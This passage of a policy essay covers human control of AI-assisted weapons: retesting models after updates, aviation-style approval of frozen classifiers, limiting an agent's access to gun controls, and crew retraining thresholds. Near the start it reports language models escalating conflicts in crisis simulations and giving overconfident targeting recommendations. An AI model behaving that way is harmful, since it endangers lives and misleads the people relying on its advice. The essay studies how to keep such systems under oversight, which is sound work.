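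cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from a European policy institute, says leading language models have escalated conflicts in crisis simulations and given overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations. It describes the evidence as preliminary. The institute also discusses a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, over the model's safety guardrails. Those guardrails affect what a model will do for its users. A change to them should therefore count as a change to the military system, even if the armed forces haven't touched their own software.

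Tsamados and colleagues recommend replacing supervision with human–machine teaming, in which people and AI adjust their roles as they work. They want both sides to share an understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, and to tell each other when something changes. They concede that shared understanding is arguably the most complicated requirement for foundation models, which are unpredictable and hard to interpret. Their proposal therefore depends on an ability the models may lack, although it suggests useful research.

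Older guidance on prior control is easier to apply now. An agent with no access to the gun's controls can't widen the sector, whatever its saved notes contain. Designers should enforce this limit outside the model, because the model may misread a written instruction to leave the gun alone. The console should also list the agent's saved instructions and show who gave each one and when it expires.

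### Retesting the system

US Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The new tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This requirement discourages continuous learning, since a weapon that changed every night would need a new test every day. But an analyst's tool that ranks buildings for attack could influence as many strikes and still fall outside the directive.

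The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which regulates civil aviation, is stricter about what may change. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them. It applies to models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and excludes learning during operation. Makers must also plan how to collect data in service and use it to check that the system remains safe. The agency has no authority over weapons, but a defence ministry could copy this arrangement and treat each retrained classifier as a new product for approval.

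Armed forces at war may not have time for full approval. Boardman and McNeish call for rapid TEVV whenever people refine, retrain or adapt a system during deployment. They don't provide a method for this or for rapidly reassessing human control in theatre, which they leave as an open problem.

A base could start with a routine that might take an hour. Engineers replay the recorded tracks and list the new errors. An operator then works through a simulated raid that includes several of those errors, and the commander checks whether the gun's limits still make sense. If the operator misses most of the new errors, the base keeps the old classifier until the crew has practised. The buyer should therefore require in the contract that the console can return to the previous version.

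### When to retrain the crew

Retesting the software doesn't show whether the crew needs retraining. Tsamados and colleagues complain that protocols for meaningful human control set no threshold for how well an operator must understand a system or how predictable the system must be. Boardman and McNeish don't say how large an update has to be before a crew's training is out of date. The compatibility score measures the size of a change but doesn't show when the change becomes dangerous.

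A project could begin by estimating how often an operator would meet the new errors an update introduces. At six new errors per 100 tracks and five tracks a night, she would face one every three or four nights and should practise before the update goes live. At one per 1,000 tracks, she would face one about every 200 nights, and a specific notice with a simulated example might be enough. Even such rare errors can kill someone, though, so a display that prompts her to check that kind of track would be better.

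Only an experiment could set a threshold between those two rates. Researchers would have crews use one classifier for a month, then give them new versions that make different numbers of new errors. Half the crews would get a written notice, and the other half would get the notice and an hour's practice on the new mistakes. The researchers would count how many nights each crew took to return to stopping the same share of wrong shots as before the update. If practice cut the delay from 15 nights to two, a monthly update might be tolerable. If it made no difference, the manufacturer should release updates less often, however good each new model is.
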